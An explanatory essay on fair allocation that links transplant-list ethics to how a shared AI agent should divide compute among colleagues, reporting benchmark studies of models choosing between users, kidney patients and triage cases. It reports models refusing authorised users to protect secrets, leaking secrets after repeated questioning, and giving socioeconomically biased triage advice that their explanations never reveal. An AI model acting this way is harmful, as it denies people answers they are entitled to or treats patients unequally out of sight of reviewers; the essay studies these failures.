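Transplantation depends on strangers agreeing to donate, so mistrust can reduce the supply of organs for everyone. Donation in Germany fell significantly in 2012, the year the false patient data at Göttingen became public. Verrel blames the scandal for the drop. In *A revealing scandal*, Rehsmann (2023), an anthropologist who spent 13 months among German liver patients and hospital staff, leaves open whether the scandal caused the drop and whether people had trusted the system in the first place.

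The timing makes a link plausible, but it can't show how large the effect was. Donation also depends on hospital staff who recognise possible donors and approach their families. If more families refused after the scandal, that would be a fairly direct sign of mistrust. But if hospitals reported fewer possible donors, the cause could be mistrust among staff or something unrelated, such as a lack of time.

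In the United States, the number of deceased kidney donors fell by about 4% in 2025, from 15,937 to 15,274, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). It was the first fall in more than a decade. The decline only began in June, so if donation had matched the previous year until then, the drop over the remaining seven months was about 7%. With 663 fewer donors, up to 1,326 fewer kidneys were available.

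That summer, news reports described procurement teams that had begun to remove organs from people who still showed signs of life, and thousands of people took their names off donor registries. Axios links the decline mainly to those reports and to a congressional investigation of patient safety. The skipping of patients is a less likely cause, because the government had criticised it in February, months before the decline began. Fear for their own safety is also likely to deter more donors than unfairness to strangers on a list.

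The registry removals themselves can explain very little of the drop. Few people die in a way that allows donation, so hardly any of those who left the registries would have become donors within months. If mistrust caused the drop, it must have done so mostly by leading families to refuse consent or procurement teams to become more cautious. More caution might be an improvement if the teams had been taking risks with patients. The number of people who die in ways that allow donation also changes from year to year, so comparing families' consent rates before and after June would be a better test than counting donors.

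### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?*, apply similar reasoning to AI alignment, the question of which goals or values an AI system should act on. They reject two common answers: that it should do what people intend, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless.

Their first objection is that both answers are incomplete when several people have a stake. Maya intends the agent to run her job, and Tom intends it to run his. Running either job would be helpful, honest and harmless, so neither answer tells the agent which to run. Their second objection is that if Maya's job has to wait, she deserves a reason she could accept without sharing Tom's values or the developer's, and "the developer wanted it to work this way" isn't one.

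Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process. On their view, a system is aligned when it treats people's claims on it fairly under those principles. The principles can differ between settings, so a hospital and a games company need not agree on what makes a request urgent. An agent that did everything Tom asked could still be misaligned if it treated Maya's claim unfairly.

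Somebody has to design the fair process, and people will disagree about that too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the problem of who should choose the principles, points to fair public deliberation, and expresses hope that more participatory methods will develop. The kidney redesign suggests that people can start with an imperfect process and improve it, but it also shows that ten years of deliberation can miss something as important as geography.

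Current training methods fall far short of this ideal. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines three: collecting moral opinions from a crowd, training on people's ratings of a model's answers, and giving the model a written constitution. It concludes that none gives an AI system enough authority to take a side where reasonable people disagree. That seems right for abortion or euthanasia, but a compute queue is an easier case because the people it affects can often meet and agree on a rule.

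### Who should set an agent's weights

The developer that trains the model is best placed to set limits that apply everywhere, such as a ban on ranking people by race or social worth. But it doesn't know whether a client report matters more than a software fix in a particular office, and the people waiting there never chose the developer to decide. It may also gain from favouring jobs that cost less to run.

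A developer's written principles can leave more undecided than they appear to. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines the people who compare a model's answers during training. When two principles conflict, these people's choices determine which one takes priority, and hardly anyone reviews those choices. The Seattle committee worked in much the same way: it had a list of factors but no weights for them.

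The organisation that deploys the agent knows its own deadlines, pays for the compute and can change a bad rule by the next morning. But it isn't independent, because the managers who set the weights also have jobs in the queue. Its customers may have to wait too, and they have no say in the weights.

Users know best how a delay would affect them, and they have more reason to accept a rule they helped to make. But ten salespeople can outvote two researchers every time. Users may also lack the time to study a formula, and people who join next month will have had no say in it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) contrasts letting the people affected decide with deferring to experts on values. Grawe knew what the life-years rule would mean for someone with a slow disease, but he needed the registry's analysts to show how far his chances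 would fall. An office likewise needs both its users' knowledge and expert analysis.

Within a company, the deploying organisation should probably make the final decision, within limits set by the developer and after consulting users. Before consulting them, it could run last month's requests through the proposed rule and show each team how its hours would have changed. If the researchers would have dropped from ten hours to two, they could object before the rule takes effect. This process doesn't need ten years, because the company can try a rule for a month and reverse it, whereas a patient who doesn't get a kidney may die before the rules are next revised.

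Getting users to accept the rule is harder for a public AI service, because the developer and the deploying organisation are often the same company and the users are strangers who can't meet to debate it. An outside auditor could do for them what the registry does for kidney patients, but only if the company shares its records. Unlike someone waiting for a kidney, a user who doesn't trust the result can often switch to a competitor. That puts some pressure on the company, but mostly to satisfy the customers it wants to keep.

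## How current AI models choose between people

A company and its staff can agree on a fair rule and still get unfair results if the model applies it badly. If the rule doesn't cover a case, the result depends on tendencies the model picked up in training. Researchers have tested both situations, but AI companies have released newer models since, so the scores describe only the models named here.

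### Following given rules

Yang and colleagues ran 26 models through the three tasks in Muses-Bench. In the first, several users send instructions, and the model has to accept the valid ones and refuse the rest. When two instructions conflict, the higher-ranking user's counts. The score for choosing is:

F₁ = 2 × (valid instructions accepted) / (all instructions accepted + all valid instructions)

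If five instructions are valid and the model accepts three of them plus one invalid instruction, it scores 6/9, or 67%. It loses points for obeying the wrong person and for ignoring the right one. A separate score, execution accuracy, measures whether the model then did what the accepted instructions asked, such as keeping a report under 100 words.

In the second task, the model controls access to confidential information, such as a salary database. An HR director is allowed to ask about it but an engineer is not, and some users lie about having permission. In the third, the model schedules a meeting by asking people when they are free.

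| Model | Choosing instructions | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised users | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5% |

These models were good at working out whom to obey, but they carried out tasks less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol's execution accuracy fell from 94.2% when users agreed to 86.8% when they didn't, so its error rate more than doubled. The accuracy of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, fell by only three percentage points.

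GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaked a secret, but it often failed people who were entitled to an answer. The tests of loyalty to one principal found the same trade-off. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, a drop that a test with one question would have missed. If Maya asks about Tom's job every day for two weeks, an agent that at first withheld his client problem may eventually reveal it, which is another reason to keep his records away from the agent that talks to her.

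Even GLM-5.3 failed in one out of five attempts to arrange a meeting. It succeeded 85.2% of the time when people gave all their free times at once, and 75.0% of the time when they gave them gradually. Llama 3 70B, an older model, often chose a time before asking everyone.

The models received everyone's messages as one block of text with names attached. A product with a separate channel for each user might do better.

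Muses-Bench tests whether a model follows the rules it is given, so it can't show whether the model would choose fair rules itself. Its fixed hierarchy is "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation", and Yang and colleagues warn that ranking people by seniority alone could entrench power inequalities.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine AI models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, choose between two patients who need the same kidney when they are given no rule for deciding. Earlier studies had put the same choices to people.

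In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, and how many dependants they had. Across 14 pairs of patients, people chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers. The models answered the same questions 60 times each and departed from their usual choice in only 0.2% to 6.2% of answers.

Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing many people with one model answering repeatedly as fair, because a hospital using a model would query it repeatedly in the same way. A patient whom most doctors would pass over still has a chance with the next doctor, but because the model's answers are consistent, that patient would lose at every hospital that used it.

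A second experiment compared eight kinds of patient, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human participants generally put age first, but sometimes passed over a younger patient who drank frequently and had had cancer. DeepSeek's two models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the one who drank less. These models in effect used tiers, like the ones for heart patients, while people considered several drawbacks together. An agent that ranked jobs this way might choose one request over another because its deadline was five minutes earlier, regardless of any other differences.

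The models agreed with people when one patient was better on every count, but often disagreed when the choice was hard. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity. Models also often chose as if neither family nor drinking habits could outweigh a patient's record of serious crimes.

Working hours and criminal records are measures of social worth, which medical ethics has rejected since the Seattle committee. But the researchers supplied those facts, and a model could reasonably infer that they mattered. The simplest protection is to leave such facts out of the data, as transplant networks do.

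When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the pairs, but the models rarely did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that chose it most often, did so much less than people.

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller open models, which means they trained them further, on the choices of 132 people. They used 30 choices from each person for training and another ten for testing. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58.0% of choices correctly to 76.7%, and from 45.2% to 65.8% when the coin was a third option. A decision tree, a much simpler program that learns a series of yes-or-no questions, scored 77.6% and 64.4% on the same data. Qwen's earlier training on text about ethics and medicine therefore gave it little or no advantage.

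Fine-tuning also made the models flip coins, but usually in different cases from people. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models didn't flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

### Blaming patients but drawing lots

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found models that readily left the choice to chance. The study tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven ran both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 versions in all.

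Two patients again needed one kidney. They were alike except that one had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs, which can contribute to kidney failure. That patient had since stopped, and the doctor expected both to recover equally well and live equally long. The first row of the table comes from a similar scenario in which some patients had not stopped.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is responsible for the habit (1 to 5) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
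| Deciding by the habit would be unfair (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Left the choice to chance | 29% | 83% |

Most people, 67.6%, gave the kidney to the patient without the habit. When the patient with the habit had known the risk, models rated that patient's responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.1 out of 7, close to the human average of 5.2. When the patient couldn't easily have known, the models' rating dropped to 2.1, while people's ratings barely moved. But even when that patient had known the risk, models gave the kidney to the other patient only about a quarter of the time.

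Part of this consistency came from the format, because each model saw many similar cases in one conversation. When the researchers asked every question separately, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Llama 4 Scout, one of the exceptions, never chose at random and almost always favoured the patient without the habit.

Hosseini and colleagues also examined the reasoning of five models. Among the answers that blamed the patient but still chose at random, 97% cited fairness as a reason to set the blame aside. This suggests the models were applying a principle, but the researchers identified these reasons by searching for keywords, and two of the models gave only an explanation written for the reader.

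Hosseini and colleagues attribute the apparent contradiction between the two kidney studies to differences in the patients. In the earlier study, the patients differed in age, health or family, and models treated those differences as good reasons to choose. In the later one, patients differed only in blame, and models did not treat blame as a good reason. The wording of the random option does not explain the contradiction, because five models still chose it 73.5% of the time when "decide randomly" was relabelled "flip a coin", compared with 79.3% before. On this account, the models were choosing randomly between equal claims, which is where a lottery is easiest to defend.

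The results on drinking complicate this explanation. Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker in the first study, but heavy drinking didn't affect most models' choices in the second. Models may treat drinking as a sign that the transplant will do less good, and the second study removed that reason by stating that both patients had the same prospects. A version about hip surgery, in which smoking raised the risk of infection after the operation, gives this idea some support. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning chose the non-smoker in 85% of those cases, after choosing at random in every kidney case. Across all the models, though, the difference between the hip and kidney cases could have been due to chance.

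The studies also tested different generations of models, and only Llama 3.3 was in both. Testing the newer models on the earlier study's patients would show how much of the contrast comes from the models rather than the cases.

### Stricter than people about fair shares

Models can also represent a claimant, as personal agents do. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge their own share of a pirate treasure of ten items split four ways, and compared their answers with those of 150 people who had seen the same divisions.

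A share is proportional if it is worth at least a quarter of the whole treasure to the pirate who gets it. It is envy-free if that pirate doesn't value any other pirate's share more. For example, if a pirate values the treasure at $236 and gets items they value at $73, the share is proportional because a quarter of the treasure is worth $59 to them. If they value another pirate's items at $90, the share isn't envy-free.

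Models generally accepted envy-free shares but were much less likely than people to accept shares that weren't envy-free. In one comparison, every share was proportional or met a slightly weaker standard, and participants could see what everyone else had received. People found 86% acceptable, while GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 19%.

The models also took more than 80% of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half. But most models never made a swap that helped another pirate and left the model itself worse off, though a substantial share of people did. Personal agents like these might find good trades that their users would overlook, but they probably wouldn't give up an hour for a colleague in greater need unless their user told them to.

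Han and colleagues point out that an exactly fair division often doesn't exist when items can't be split. An agent that strictly required one could block a deal that would have left everyone better off, including its own user.

The wording of the question also changed which standard of fairness the models applied. When asked whether a share was acceptable, they mostly compared it with an equal portion or with other people's shares. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they based their answers mainly on their own gain. A designer who writes "Would you trade?" instead of "Is this acceptable?" is therefore choosing a standard, perhaps without realising it.

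### When agents negotiate

Some developers hope that several agents will correct each other's biases. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had pairs of agents divide three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, medicines and nursing hours among eight patients. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5, both older models. In each pair, one agent had documents on an ethical theory to guide it. The other had either no such guidance or orders to favour certain demographic groups over medical need. The researchers ran 600 debates of three rounds each.

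In one set of debates, the guided agent followed the philosopher John Rawls's principle of doing the most for whoever is worst off. The researchers measured what share of the worst-off patient's needs each agent's final proposal met.

| Partner | Guided agent's proposal | Partner's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical guidance | 67% | 37% |
| Orders to discriminate | 59% | 6% |

The guided agent did slightly worse for that patient when it faced a biased partner, and the partner's proposal still left the patient with almost nothing. Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate can produce a fairer result than either agent would reach alone. Their main results don't establish this, because they list the agents' final proposals separately and omit the first-round figures that would show how much each agent changed its proposal. The measure is also crude, because it counts a need as met if the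 patient gets any amount, so one hour of nursing scores the same as forty.

Chaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a fully fair outcome to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can always respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's views of those two, and avoid giving one person all the power. The theorem does limit voting rules, but an agent with orders to discriminate would refuse to compromise under any rule. A ban on ranking patients by race belongs in the allocator, so that enforcing it doesn't depend on anyone winning an argument.

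### When a social label changes the advice

Biased instructions are easy to spot, but a model can also treat people differently without them. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) repeatedly described the same patient to three models, changing only the patient's circumstances. The patient had a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of dangerous pressure inside the skull.

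Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the patient to the emergency room in 23% of replies when the patient lived in one of the city's "nicer postcodes", and in 73% when the patient lived in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 63% of replies when the patient had private insurance and 100% when they had none. GPT-5.4-mini's rate ranged only from 87% to 100%, and this variation may be due to chance because each figure is based on 30 replies.

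Gemini also treated patients differently based on ZIP code alone. It sent 75.1% of patients from poor areas to the emergency room, compared with 63.7% of those from rich areas. The gap was in the same direction in all six pairs of areas. The other two models showed no reliable effect. None of Gemini's 2,100 replies to patients with ZIP codes mentioned income or location, so nobody could have found the pattern by reading its explanations.

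Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent attention whoever has them, so the model was failing its richer patients. That is convincing for this headache, the only complaint in the study. With milder symptoms, access to a doctor could be a good reason to give different advice, as long as the model stated it. Someone without insurance may be unable to see a doctor next week, while an American emergency room has to treat them.

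In a full emergency room, favouring poorer patients pushes other patients down the queue. The errors also don't always favour disadvantaged people. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for others with the same symptoms. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

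Telling a model to ignore such details helps, but not reliably. A one-sentence instruction removed the gap between Claude's patients and reduced Gemini's from 50 points to 17. Gemini's ZIP code gap fell from 11.4 points to 5.8. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on children's emergency cases, with a similar instruction in every prompt. Adding one detail, such as the family's insurance or need for an interpreter, still changed the urgency level that the basic version of Qwen2.5-7B assigned in 16.0% of cases.

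Fine-tuning that model on triage cases cut the figure to 5.3%, the lowest overall. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not reliably more consistent. A consistent model can still be inaccurate, since one that gave every child the same urgency level would never change its answer.

A company can run the same kind of test on a shared agent by submitting one request many times, changing only the sender's job title, team or writing style, and counting how often the request's place in the queue changes. Reading the agent's explanations can't replace this test, as the ZIP code example showed.

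### Is agreement with the public the right standard?

The kidney and treasure studies compare models with ordinary people, which makes any difference look like a fault in the model. Public opinion does matter, because patients have to live with the results of an allocation system and donors can withdraw from one that offends them.

But most people in these studies would have given the kidney to the patient with more dependants, or to the one without the bad habit. The Seattle committee also counted dependants. The US scores for hearts, livers and lungs don't count them, or deduct points for past habits. The models that chose at random were closer than the public to transplant policy on whether to blame patients for their habits. Hosseini and colleagues describe the gap between models and people without siding with people.

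It is also hard to establish what the public thinks. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. The participants gave the same facts different weights. Some added up points for each patient, while others ignored most of the facts to make the choice manageable. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their answers. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each approach is, but they suggest that a model trained on quick survey answers may copy opinions that people would revise after some thought.

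Even when people's opinions are stable, it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to agree with them. If 60% of people choose one patient and 40% the other, a model that follows the majority will always choose the first patient, while a model that reproduces the split will choose the first patient 60% of the time. The second model is in effect running a weighted lottery with odds taken from a survey. The Pittsburgh hospitals also used a weighted lottery, but they chose the odds deliberately and could defend each one. A split in public opinion shows that the question is contested, not that the second patient deserves a 40% chance. A model would be more useful if it reported this disagreement to the people who set the rule.

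Surveys can still help those people, as one helped the lung committee. But participants usually see two imaginary patients and never learn how their answers would affect everyone else. The kidney patients who objected in Dallas had seen simulations of such effects.

It is therefore better to judge an AI agent by how well its choices match a rule that the affected people have examined than by how well they match strangers' first reactions. The agent should also recognise when the rule doesn't cover a case, and ask. The little evidence on this is discouraging. In one version of their test, Dickerson and colleagues replaced the option to flip a coin with "I need more information", and the models still rarely chose it.

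## How an AI agent could ration its time among users

Engineers divided scarce computing time among users long before AI agents existed. Most of their rules are based on how much time each person uses rather than how badly they need it, so nobody has to judge whose work matters more.

### How computers share capacity

Some programs for running language models, including vLLM and SGLang, handle requests first come, first served, according to *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Under this rule, a customer who sends a thousand requests at once delays everyone who arrives later.

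Many services therefore set a quota, such as a maximum number of requests per minute. But *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) points out that a quota still applies when nobody else wants the machine, so customers can end up waiting while chips sit idle.

Max-min fairness avoids that waste. Everyone gets an equal share, except that people who need less take only what they need and the others divide the rest equally. Suppose three colleagues share ten hours. Equal shares would be 3 hours 20 minutes each, but one colleague needs only two hours, so the other two get four hours each. Nobody gains by overstating their needs, because the first colleague would only get time they can't use and the other two would still get four hours each.

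Equal shares are harder to define when jobs need processors and memory in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes giving everyone the same fraction of their dominant resource, which is whichever resource they take the largest fraction of.

In the standard example, two users share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Lena's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so her dominant resource is memory. Each of Raj's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so his is processors, at 1/3 per task. If Lena runs *x* tasks and Raj runs *y*, equal dominant shares mean:

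2*x*/9 = *y*/3, so *y* = 2*x*/3

The processors run out first, when *x* + 3*y* = 9. Replacing *y* with 2*x*/3 gives 3*x* = 9, so Lena runs three tasks and Raj runs two.

| | Tasks | Processors | Memory | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 3 | 3 | 12 GB | 2/3 of the memory |
| Raj | 2 | 6 | 2 GB | 2/3 of the processors |
| Unused | – | 0 | 4 GB | – |

If Lena and Raj had split the machine equally, each would have had 4.5 processors and 9 GB. Lena could then have finished only two tasks and Raj only one, so both gain by sharing.

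Raj can't do better by lying. If he says each task needs 2 GB, he still gets enough processors for two tasks. If he says each needs 4 processors, he gets the same six processors but only 1.5 GB of memory, which is too little for two tasks. Ghodsi and colleagues compare this with a market in which each user starts with half of everything and trades. In that market, Raj could raise his share of the processors from 55% to 60% by doubling his memory claim, which would cut Lena's share of the memory from 91% to 80%.

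Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers groups whose members may want anything. Dominant resource fairness assumes that everyone wants to run as many of their own tasks as possible.

Cruder rules have led people to cheat. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy for a set share of the time, such as 80%. Some users ran pointless loops to reach that threshold, much as hospitals once put liver patients in intensive care to move them up the transplant list.

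### Sharing a language model

A scheduler for language models has the added problem that it can't know how long a reply will be until the model has written it. Sheng and colleagues' Virtual Token Counter deals with this by keeping a running total for each customer of the tokens (pieces of words) that the model has read and written for them. Written tokens can count for more because they take more computation to produce. The scheduler then serves whichever waiting customer has the lowest total. It raises the total of anyone who rejoins the queue, so that people can't build up priority while they are away and then shut out everyone else.

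Users who get equal totals over a day can still face a terrible wait at a particular moment. Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, ran one very demanding customer alongside a modest one. With their own scheduler, FairInference, the modest customer waited 3.2 seconds for the first token. The wait was 66 times as long, about three and a half minutes, on SGLang with no fairness rule, and 28 times as long with the Virtual Token Counter. FairInference limits the delay of each token for customers who stay within their fair share. If a token would take *d* seconds when customers have separate, equal shares of the machine, it must arrive within *d* + δ seconds when they share it, where the operator chooses δ.

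Agents make many requests in the course of one job, and the delays add up. Lee and colleagues therefore measure the slowdown of the whole job:

Slowdown = (running time while sharing + waiting time) / running time alone

A job that would take 10 minutes with the machine to itself but takes 25 has a slowdown of 2.5. That might only mean the machine was busy, so a second measure compares the work each job received with what it would have received under equal sharing. If the job's fair share was half the machine for those 25 minutes, it should have received 12.5 minutes' worth of work, but it received 10. Dividing 12.5 by 10 gives 1.25, and any figure above 1 means the job got less than its share.

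Lee and colleagues' scheduler, Duru, moves forward the jobs that have fallen furthest behind. It cut this ratio by 44.4% on average at the 99th percentile, the level that only the worst-treated 1% of jobs exceed. It still completed 92% to 127% as much work as the systems they compared it with. *Justitia* (2025) also schedules whole agents, in the order they would finish under equal sharing.

The ratio would help people who share an agent tell whether everyone's jobs were slow that day or theirs were treated worse than the others. It doesn't measure whether a delay mattered, so two jobs with the same slowdown count the same even if one of them missed a deadline.

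### How AI companies limit use

AI companies ration mostly by time and price. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, in addition to its five-hour limits. Willison (2025) quotes the company's estimate that the new limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and its example of one user who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". According to VentureBeat, many developers objected that Anthropic was punishing more people for the actions of a few.

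OpenAI dropped its five-hour limit on two agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, after releasing GPT-5.6. *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI restored the limit on August 25, 2026, for Plus subscribers but not for those on the more expensive Pro plan. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by tbreak, said the limit spreads the load on the company's computers and stops new users from accidentally using up a whole week's allowance in one sitting.

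AI companies give more usage to customers who pay more. In spring 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed Pro plans with 5 or 20 times the Codex usage of Plus, before a temporary promotion doubled the smaller figure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists 15 messages a month to the GPT-6 Pro model for standard business users and 50 a week for premium users, about 14 times as many. Cloud companies also sell priority. Lee and colleagues' survey found options ranging from private chips and guaranteed capacity to discounted services that can run slowly or later.

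How an agent measures use matters as much as the limit it sets. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had undercounted use of its new GPT-6.2 models. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) reports that subscribers could now reach their limits up to 40% faster, so an allowance that had lasted seven hours would last five. OpenAI did not charge for the use it had missed and offered subscribers on four plans a one-time reset, according to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026). OpenAI had also merged the separate ChatGPT and Codex allowances. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that one subscriber then used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, and that users complained they couldn't see how OpenAI calculated it.

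None of these limits measures need. A subscriber with a deadline tonight and one who is just experimenting reach the limit at the same point. They can then wait or buy credits, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. Willingness to pay partly reflects need, but it reflects wealth at least as much. Some subscribers also earn free resets through promotions and referrals, which have nothing to do with need. A liver patient whose score doesn't reflect the main danger to them can ask a review board for an exception and appeal if it refuses, but a subscriber who hits a limit has no equivalent process.

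Leaving need out makes dominant resource fairness harder to cheat, which matters to a company that could not check claims of urgency from millions of customers. The medical methods are more useful to a small group, such as six colleagues with a shared calendar, because its members can check each other's claims.

### Six colleagues, ten hours and three reviews

Suppose Maya, Tom, Ines, Omar, Jack and Priya share an agent. Each day it has ten hours of compute to divide among jobs, which can run at the same time, and a human reviewer who can approve three pieces of work. On Tuesday morning, the six users together ask for 17 hours of compute and four reviews.

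At intake, each user tells the agent how many hours the job needs, whether it needs a review, when the result is due and who can't continue without it. The agent fills in the same short form for everyone and shows each user theirs to correct. An ordinary program handles the rest of the rationing, because Han and colleagues found that a model's standard of fairness can shift with the wording of a question.

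The program looks up each deadline in the project calendar and checks it by messaging the people who are waiting. Tom's deadline isn't in the calendar because his client phoned that morning. He can claim it anyway if he accepts ten points off all his scores for the next two weeks. He gets the points back if he later provides evidence, such as an email from the client.

Until noon, the program reserves two hours and one review for emergencies. The group has agreed that an emergency is a fault that stops customers from using the product.

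**Ranking.** The group has also agreed on a score:

Score = 50 / (working days left) + 5 × (people waiting, up to 4) + (30 − recent share)

A job with no deadline gets no points for the first part. For other jobs, the points rise steeply as the deadline approaches, from 10 with five days left to 50 with one, like the urgency curve for lungs. The last part can't fall below zero. The recent share is the person's percentage of the hours or of the reviews over the past five days, whichever is larger, a rule borrowed from dominant resource fairness. Ines used 12% of the hours and 20% of the reviews, so her recent share is 20%.

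| | Needs | Deadline | People waiting | Recent use | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 2 hours, review | 50 | 15 | 16 | 81 | Runs in the morning |
| Tom | 3 hours, review | 50 | 5 | 8 | 63 | Runs at noon |
| Ines | 3 hours, review | 50 | 0 | 10 | 60 | Runs in the morning |
| Omar | 2 hours | 25 | 10 | 18 | 53 | Runs in the morning |
| Jack | 3 hours, review | 10 | 0 | 30 | 40 | Waits |
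| Priya | 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Waits |

Eight hours and two reviews are available in the morning. Maya's job goes first and leaves six hours and one review. Tom's job has the next highest score, and Ines's is three points behind it. Any job within five points of the highest remaining score enters a draw with equal odds, because one waiting person adds five points and people can reasonably disagree about who counts as waiting. Ines wins the draw.

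Tom's job now has to wait for a review. Omar's doesn't need one, and the program runs it early because doing so still leaves the three hours Tom will need at noon. No emergency comes up, so the program releases the reserve at noon, and Tom's job uses the last three hours and the last review. If an emergency had come up, Tom could have missed his client's deadline because he lost a draw.

A first-come, first-served rule would have given all ten hours to Priya, Jack and Tom if they had asked first, in that order, and the three people waiting for Maya's result would have lost a day. An equal split would have given everyone 1 hour 40 minutes, too little to finish anyone's job.

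The order depends heavily on the weights. If recent use counted double, Tom and Omar would each score 71 and Ines and Jack would each score 70, so the draw would decide almost all of the order after Maya.

The program logs every score, every draw and every job that ran ahead of a higher-scoring one. Omar's entry would show that his job, with 53 points, ran before Tom's, with 63, because no review was free.

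**Appeal.** The calendar shows that Jack's report is due in five days, but he needs three of those days to write it after the job finishes. He appeals to an office manager who has no jobs in the queue, and the manager agrees that his deadline is two days away. By Wednesday he has one day left, so he scores 50 + 30 = 80 instead of 42.5. The decision applies from the next morning, so no one who already has a place loses it. The manager also changes the form so that everyone enters the date they need the result, and the next person with this problem won't have to appeal.

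Each month, someone with no jobs in the queue compares the log with the rule, checks a sample of the claims, and looks at who waited longest. Suppose jobs with deadlines waited one day on average and Priya's research jobs waited eight, even though everyone followed the rule. A job with no deadline and nobody waiting for it can never score more than 30, so the rule keeps her jobs at the bottom of the queue. Reserving a small share of the agent's time for research would fix that.

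Six people in one room could settle much of this by talking. The procedure is worth the trouble when requests arrive overnight, the group grows, or the same person keeps losing out in those discussions.

### What happens when Priya exaggerates

Priya is tired of waiting, so on Tuesday she says her job is due the next day and that four people need it. If the program accepts her claims, her score rises from 2 to 72 and she moves up to second.

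| | Honest requests | Priya's claim believed |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that run | Maya, Ines, Omar, Tom | Maya, Priya, Ines |
| Hours used | 10 | 9 |
| Deadlines missed | None | Tom's |

Ines wins the draw but has to wait until noon, because only two unreserved hours are left after Maya's and Priya's jobs. Omar's job would fit into those two hours, but it would leave Ines too little time. Once her job has started, one hour remains, which is too short for either Tom or Omar. Because of one false claim, two colleagues miss their turn and an hour is wasted.

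The checks stop most of this. Priya's deadline isn't in the calendar, and the four people don't confirm that they are waiting, so her score stays at 2. She could still claim an unrecorded deadline, as Tom did, and take a ten-point deduction. That would bring her score to 52, close to Omar's 53, but her job needs four hours and only three are left when Omar's turn comes. She would gain nothing that day and carry the deduction for two weeks.

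A smaller job might have got through, so the deduction discourages false claims but doesn't prevent all of them. It also works better on users who care about their next few requests than on those who need the agent only once.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

All six colleagues are principals of their agent and could tell it to run their own job first, whereas patients aren't principals of the transplant network. This makes the medical lesson of setting the rule before the shortage more important for the agent, because without a rule it can obey one principal only by disobeying another. The lesson that claimants shouldn't rearrange the queue themselves applies less strongly. A patient can't give a friend their place on the liver list, but the agent can let Tom and Ines swap places if they want to, as long as nobody else waits longer.

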